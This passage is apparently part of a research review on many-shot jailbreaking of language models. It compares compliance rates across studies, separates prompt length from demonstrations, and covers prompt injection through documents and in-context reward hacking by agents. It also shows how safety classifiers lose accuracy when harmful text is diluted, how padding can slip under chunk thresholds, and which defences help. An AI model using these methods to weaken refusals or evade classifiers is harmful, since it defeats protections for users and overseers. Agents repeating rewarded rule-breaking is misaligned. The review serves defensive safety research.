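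Llama 3.1 8B's result in *What Really Matters* disagrees with two earlier ones. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, the model gave inappropriate answers to about 45% of one set of harmful requests after 48 shots, and in the SafeEnd study it peaked at 63.5%. Different requests could explain some of the gap, because several models had already refused the 50 used in *What Really Matters*. Formatting may matter more, because the prompts in that paper labelled the turns with a plain "User" and "Assistant". Ackerman and Panickssery found that replacing the model's standard markers with invented labels cut its harmful-response rate from about 45% to 1%.

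*What Really Matters* reports in an appendix that the NLL of Llama 3.1 8B's harmful answers fell steadily while its harmful-response rate stayed close to zero. Earlier sections described the same gap between the two measurements for long answers. The result also weakens any forecast for a million tokens that relies on the NLL alone, since the NLL could halve without the model complying more often.

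### Length or demonstrations?

In an ordinary many-shot test, each added demonstration also makes the prompt longer, so the test can't separate the effect of more demonstrations from the effect of a longer prompt. *What Really Matters* separated them by varying the length of the demonstrations. For these comparisons, however, the prompt opened with an instruction telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied. The table shows the two models that complied most often at full length.

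| Model | 128 shots, 128,000 tokens | 512 shots, 128,000 tokens | 2,048 shots, 128,000 tokens | 128 shots, 32,000 tokens | 128 shots, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.0% | 86.6% | 64.0% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3% | 84.8% | 80.0% | 4.2% | 68.0% |

For Qwen2.5 7B, the number of tokens in the prompt predicts the compliance rate far better than the number of demonstrations. The model complied with most requests at 128,000 tokens, however many demonstrations filled them, but with very few after 128 demonstrations in a shorter prompt. If only the number of demonstrations mattered, 2,048 should have worked much better than 128. Llama 3.1 70B behaved similarly at full length, but it also complied with 68% of requests after just 8,000 tokens, which length doesn't explain.

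The study concludes that length is the primary factor and that the content of the demonstrations matters little, but its results at full length don't fully support the second claim. Llama 3.1 70B's compliance rate was 85% with 512 harmful pairs and 33% with 512 harmless pairs. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 87% and 71%. At shorter lengths, compliance was often higher with harmless pairs than with harmful ones, especially in the Llama models.

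That reversal is hard to explain if models simply imitate the demonstrations. One possible reason is Meta's safety training, which included long runs of unsafe examples followed by safe behaviour and may have taught the models to treat such runs as a warning. The version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning gave more harmful answers after harmful demonstrations than after harmless ones, as expected.

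The rates also rose and fell in a way that neither account predicts. With the same override instruction, Llama 3.1 70B's rate was 3% with no demonstrations, 47% after one harmful pair, 34% after four and 0% after 16, before reaching 85% at 512. One pair adds only about 250 tokens, so length can't have caused the first rise. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate, measured with its filters off, rose from 14% with no demonstrations to 46% with four, then stayed between 21% and 38% up to 512. Gemini had one of the longest context windows of its time, but an attacker would have gained nothing by increasing the number of demonstrations from four to as many as 512.

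These comparisons used the override instruction, so they measure how length affects a model that the prompt has already pushed towards complying. They can't establish that ordinary long documents weaken refusals. Three other studies address that question more directly.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) included a control condition that placed an explicit harmful request inside a long context and ended with a neutral question asking the model to combine the information. They tested 15 models on 100 requests, with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any score below 5 counted as safe.

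| Model | No added context | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 100% safe | 96% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without Gemini 3 Flash, the average at 64,000 tokens is 97%. Long contexts therefore had a large effect on Gemini 3 Flash but only a small one on most of these models. The scores could understate the problem, because a model also counted as safe if it overlooked the request or only partly answered it. The models refused less reliably when they had to infer the harmful request from scattered information, which is a different weakness from copying demonstrations.

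Hadeliya and colleagues studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web search. They took tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless agent tasks, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In the main experiment, the padding was random tokens placed after the task description, and it contained no demonstrations.

Padding affected the models' refusal rates differently. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. Its rate fell to about 10% with 200,000 tokens according to the paper's abstract, but only halved according to the results section. GPT-5's rate stayed very high, and DeepSeek-V3.1's dipped slightly before jumping near the end of its context window.

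The benchmark's public test set has only 44 distinct tasks, and the study used the easiest version of each. With so few tasks, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from 27% to 55%. The rises and falls are large enough to be reliable despite that uncertainty, but smaller differences between lengths are not. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, because refusals rose sharply in some models once the padding reached a certain length. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell by half with 200,000 tokens of padding, so confusion may explain some of its refusals.

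Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that long harmless contexts made several models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Length can change refusals without any demonstrations, but the size and even the direction of the change vary between models. Demonstrations can also work in short prompts. In the multimodal tests, 12 of them raised the rates of seven models by 30 to 40 percentage points. Anil and colleagues found that content mattered for Claude 2.0, because a narrow set of demonstrations from the wrong topic failed at lengths where matching ones worked. A curve measured on long prompts probably combines the effects of length and demonstrations, in proportions that may change as the prompt grows. To separate them, researchers could hold the total length fixed and replace demonstrations with neutral text, using an ordinary instruction.

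### Conversations, documents and agents

Besides many-shot prompts, Anil and colleagues worry that long context windows could allow a model's behaviour to drift during a long conversation. Their example is Sydney, the model behind Microsoft's Bing Chat, which behaved erratically in long exchanges before the company restricted their length. This kind of drift doesn't require an attacker to prepare demonstrations, because the model's own earlier answers fill the window.

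Two of the studies described earlier measure parts of this. The multimodal tests spread demonstrations over several turns, and Liu and colleagues presented bad advice as the assistant's earlier answers. In both studies, the researchers wrote the earlier turns, so the results show what a model does after bad answers appear in a conversation, but not how often a model gives such answers in a normal conversation.

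Another risk is that someone could hide instructions or misleading examples in a textbook or web page that a user later gives to the model. This is a form of prompt injection, and the user may have no bad intentions. The results from Liu and colleagues are mildly reassuring about examples in documents, since the same bad advice had almost no effect on Gemini when it appeared as excerpts. But an injected document can also contain direct commands, which their experiment didn't test. The arithmetic tests by Zaremba and colleagues came closer to that situation, because the model had to ignore a marked block of text, and longer blocks still misled it more often.

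Agents raise a further concern because they work towards a goal and see the results of their own actions. If an agent finds a shortcut that breaks a rule but earns a reward, the record stays in its context window. Anil and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn from this record and repeat the behaviour, even though its weights haven't changed. They call these in-context reward hacks.

Long tasks could matter because an agent's own violations stay in its context window as demonstrations. If an agent breaks a rule in 1 of every 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one violation over 200 steps is 18%. Whether that violation makes another noticeably more likely depends on how much the agent's many harmless steps offset it. The multimodal study suggests that harmless demonstrations reduce the effect of harmful ones, but only a little.

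Hadeliya and colleagues tested how context length affects agents, not what agents learn from the context. Their padding sometimes came before the task, to imitate a window full of past interactions, but it contained no record of the agent's own choices. They also found a problem specific to agents. In a small share of refused tasks, the agent had already begun to act and might have gathered information or called a tool before stopping. Counting refusals alone would classify these cases as safe.

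To test directly whether agents learn from their history, researchers could let agents work for hundreds of steps and record every violation. Researchers could then remove the first violation from some of the histories, let the agents continue, and compare how often agents with edited and unedited histories break the rules again.

Anil and colleagues also mention that a long window can supply knowledge a model lacks. A model that couldn't give dangerous technical help on its own might be able to with several textbooks in its prompt. The NLL curve and the harmful-response rate don't measure this risk, which concerns what the model can do once it complies.

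### How much of the window models use

Some of the tokens in a context window may have no effect on the model's output. Grok 4 Fast accepts 2 million tokens, but its score on harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding and reached zero at 200,000. At 340 tokens each, about 5,900 demonstrations fit in its window, but only about 290 would be usable if demonstrations stopped having an effect at 100,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano also scored far lower with 200,000 tokens of padding than with none, on both harmful and harmless tasks.

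This protection depends on the prompt's layout and content. Hadeliya and colleagues found that performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. A many-shot prompt likewise puts the request at the end, right after the latest demonstrations. GPT-4.1-nano's performance also dropped less with coherent padding than with random tokens, so the drop after random padding probably exaggerates how badly a model would use a long series of well-formed questions and answers.

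Newer models may also use long prompts better. On harmless tasks with up to 64,000 tokens of context, Fu and colleagues found that models could combine scattered pieces of information with high accuracy. They saw little sign of the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models overlook text far from either end of the prompt. Developers want models to use their whole context window, so any safety that comes from models overlooking part of a prompt will shrink as developers succeed.

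A model that handles long prompts poorly won't necessarily refuse harmful requests. As prompts grew longer, Grok 4 Fast became both worse at its tasks and less likely to refuse harmful ones. Its failures kept it from doing much damage, but a version with the same refusal rate and better long-context skills would be more dangerous.

### Cost and access

Longer prompts cost more, usually in proportion to the number of tokens. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, a 70,000-token prompt would cost 14 cents and a million-token prompt would cost $2. These amounts would hardly deter someone who wanted a single answer, but they would add up for anyone sending thousands of requests.

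Longer prompts also bring diminishing returns. If K is 0, halving the NLL takes 2^(1/α) times as many tokens, which is about ten times as many when α is 0.3 and two and a half times as many when α is 0.76. At the lower exponent, an attacker would fill even a very large window after one or two halvings.

The same prices make safety testing expensive, because a developer has to pay for enough samples to estimate how often attacks succeed, while an attacker needs only one success. Measuring a rate of 5% to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,800 independent answers, as calculated earlier. With million-token prompts, one point on the curve would take 1.8 billion tokens and cost $3,600 at the invented price. Hadeliya and colleagues stopped testing GPT-5 on harmless tasks beyond 10,000 tokens of padding, partly because of the cost.

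The plain attack also requires control of the dialogue format, which in early 2024 meant using the API. A user could still paste an imitation dialogue into a single message, but the earlier tests with changed labels suggest that this works better on Claude 2.0 than on Llama 3.1 8B. Restricting access to the format may therefore protect small models better than large ones. It does little to protect businesses and agents that use the API, because supplying earlier turns is part of that service.

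### Classifiers outside the model

A company can screen a prompt with a separate classifier before passing it to the model. A prompt containing hundreds of harmful questions with harmful answers should be easy to detect, because almost every part of it is evidence of the attack. But developers have trained and tested most such classifiers on short texts.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 classifiers that detect harmful text, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, on texts of 256 to 32,768 words. In one condition, a single harmful passage sat among harmless sentences from Wikipedia. In the other, copies of the harmful passage filled the whole text. The table gives the average share of harmful texts that the classifiers flagged.

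| Condition | 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage among harmless text | 76% | 25% |
| The harmful passage repeated throughout | 85% | 68% |

Most of the loss came from dilution. As harmless text took up more of the input, the classifiers gave less attention to the harmful passage, and their scores moved towards "safe". Chen, Wu and Hu measured attention in six of the classifiers and found that attention to the passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. This didn't happen when the passage filled the whole text.

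A many-shot prompt is closer to the repeated condition, so classifiers should detect it more reliably than a harmful request buried in a long document. The match is imperfect, because a many-shot prompt contains different questions and answers instead of copies of one passage. Classifiers would still miss roughly a third of many-shot prompts at the longest length tested, about 44,000 tokens. That is shorter than the longest prompts in the 2024 experiments and a small fraction of a million-token window.

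Classifiers differed widely around these averages. On diluted texts, the share that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged fell from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard's fell from 86% to almost nothing. At full length, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs didn't follow the required format, and the study counted those as errors. Long texts caused few additional false alarms. On average, the share of safe texts that classifiers passed fell by only 1.3 percentage points.

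Splitting the prompt into pieces and checking each one separately avoids much of the dilution. Doing this with settings that depended on the length of the text raised the average score of six classifiers by 22% across five benchmarks. But every piece adds another chance for a false alarm. If a million-token document is split into 100 pieces and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, about 63% of harmless documents would contain at least one flagged piece.

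A company could avoid this problem for many-shot prompts with a simple rule that blocks a prompt only when the classifier flags, say, half of its pieces. Nearly every piece of a many-shot prompt would contain harmful demonstrations, while scattered false alarms would almost never reach that threshold. The rule would fail against a single harmful request in a long document, and an attacker could try to stay below the threshold by mixing in harmless pairs. Evidence from the multimodal study suggests that this would weaken the demonstrations only slightly, so the company would need to test the threshold against such mixtures.

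If length alone can weaken a model's refusals, screening prompts for harmful demonstrations isn't enough, since a long prompt could contain nothing suspicious except the final request. A classifier that checks the model's answer is more likely to catch a harmful response. Answers are usually much shorter than prompts, though some newer models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Shortening the window instead

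The most obvious remedy is to reduce the context window, but Anil and colleagues call this undesirable because it makes the model less useful. Judging by Claude 2.0's results, the window would have to be too short to hold a long essay. The model's harmful-response rate stayed below 2% in every category up to 8 shots, or about 2,700 tokens, but the rate for deception reached 6% at 16 shots, or 5,400 tokens.

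Even that limit wouldn't be dependable, because 2,700 tokens would hold about 42 demonstrations of 64 tokens each, the length of the shortest ones in *What Really Matters*. A token limit restricts demonstrations only indirectly, and it affects every user, including those who send no demonstrations.

With shorter context windows, users could no longer ask about a whole book, contract or codebase at once. They would also lose some of the benefit of harmless demonstrations. *What Really Matters* cites experiments in which performance on ordinary tasks kept improving with prompts of up to a million tokens. Agents would have to discard or summarise their earlier work much sooner, which could remove bad examples from their history but also the instructions they were supposed to follow.

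A company could reserve the longest prompts for customers it has vetted. This would make deliberate misuse harder but do little about hidden text in documents or an agent's own mistakes, because these can enter the context window even when a trustworthy customer is using the model normally.
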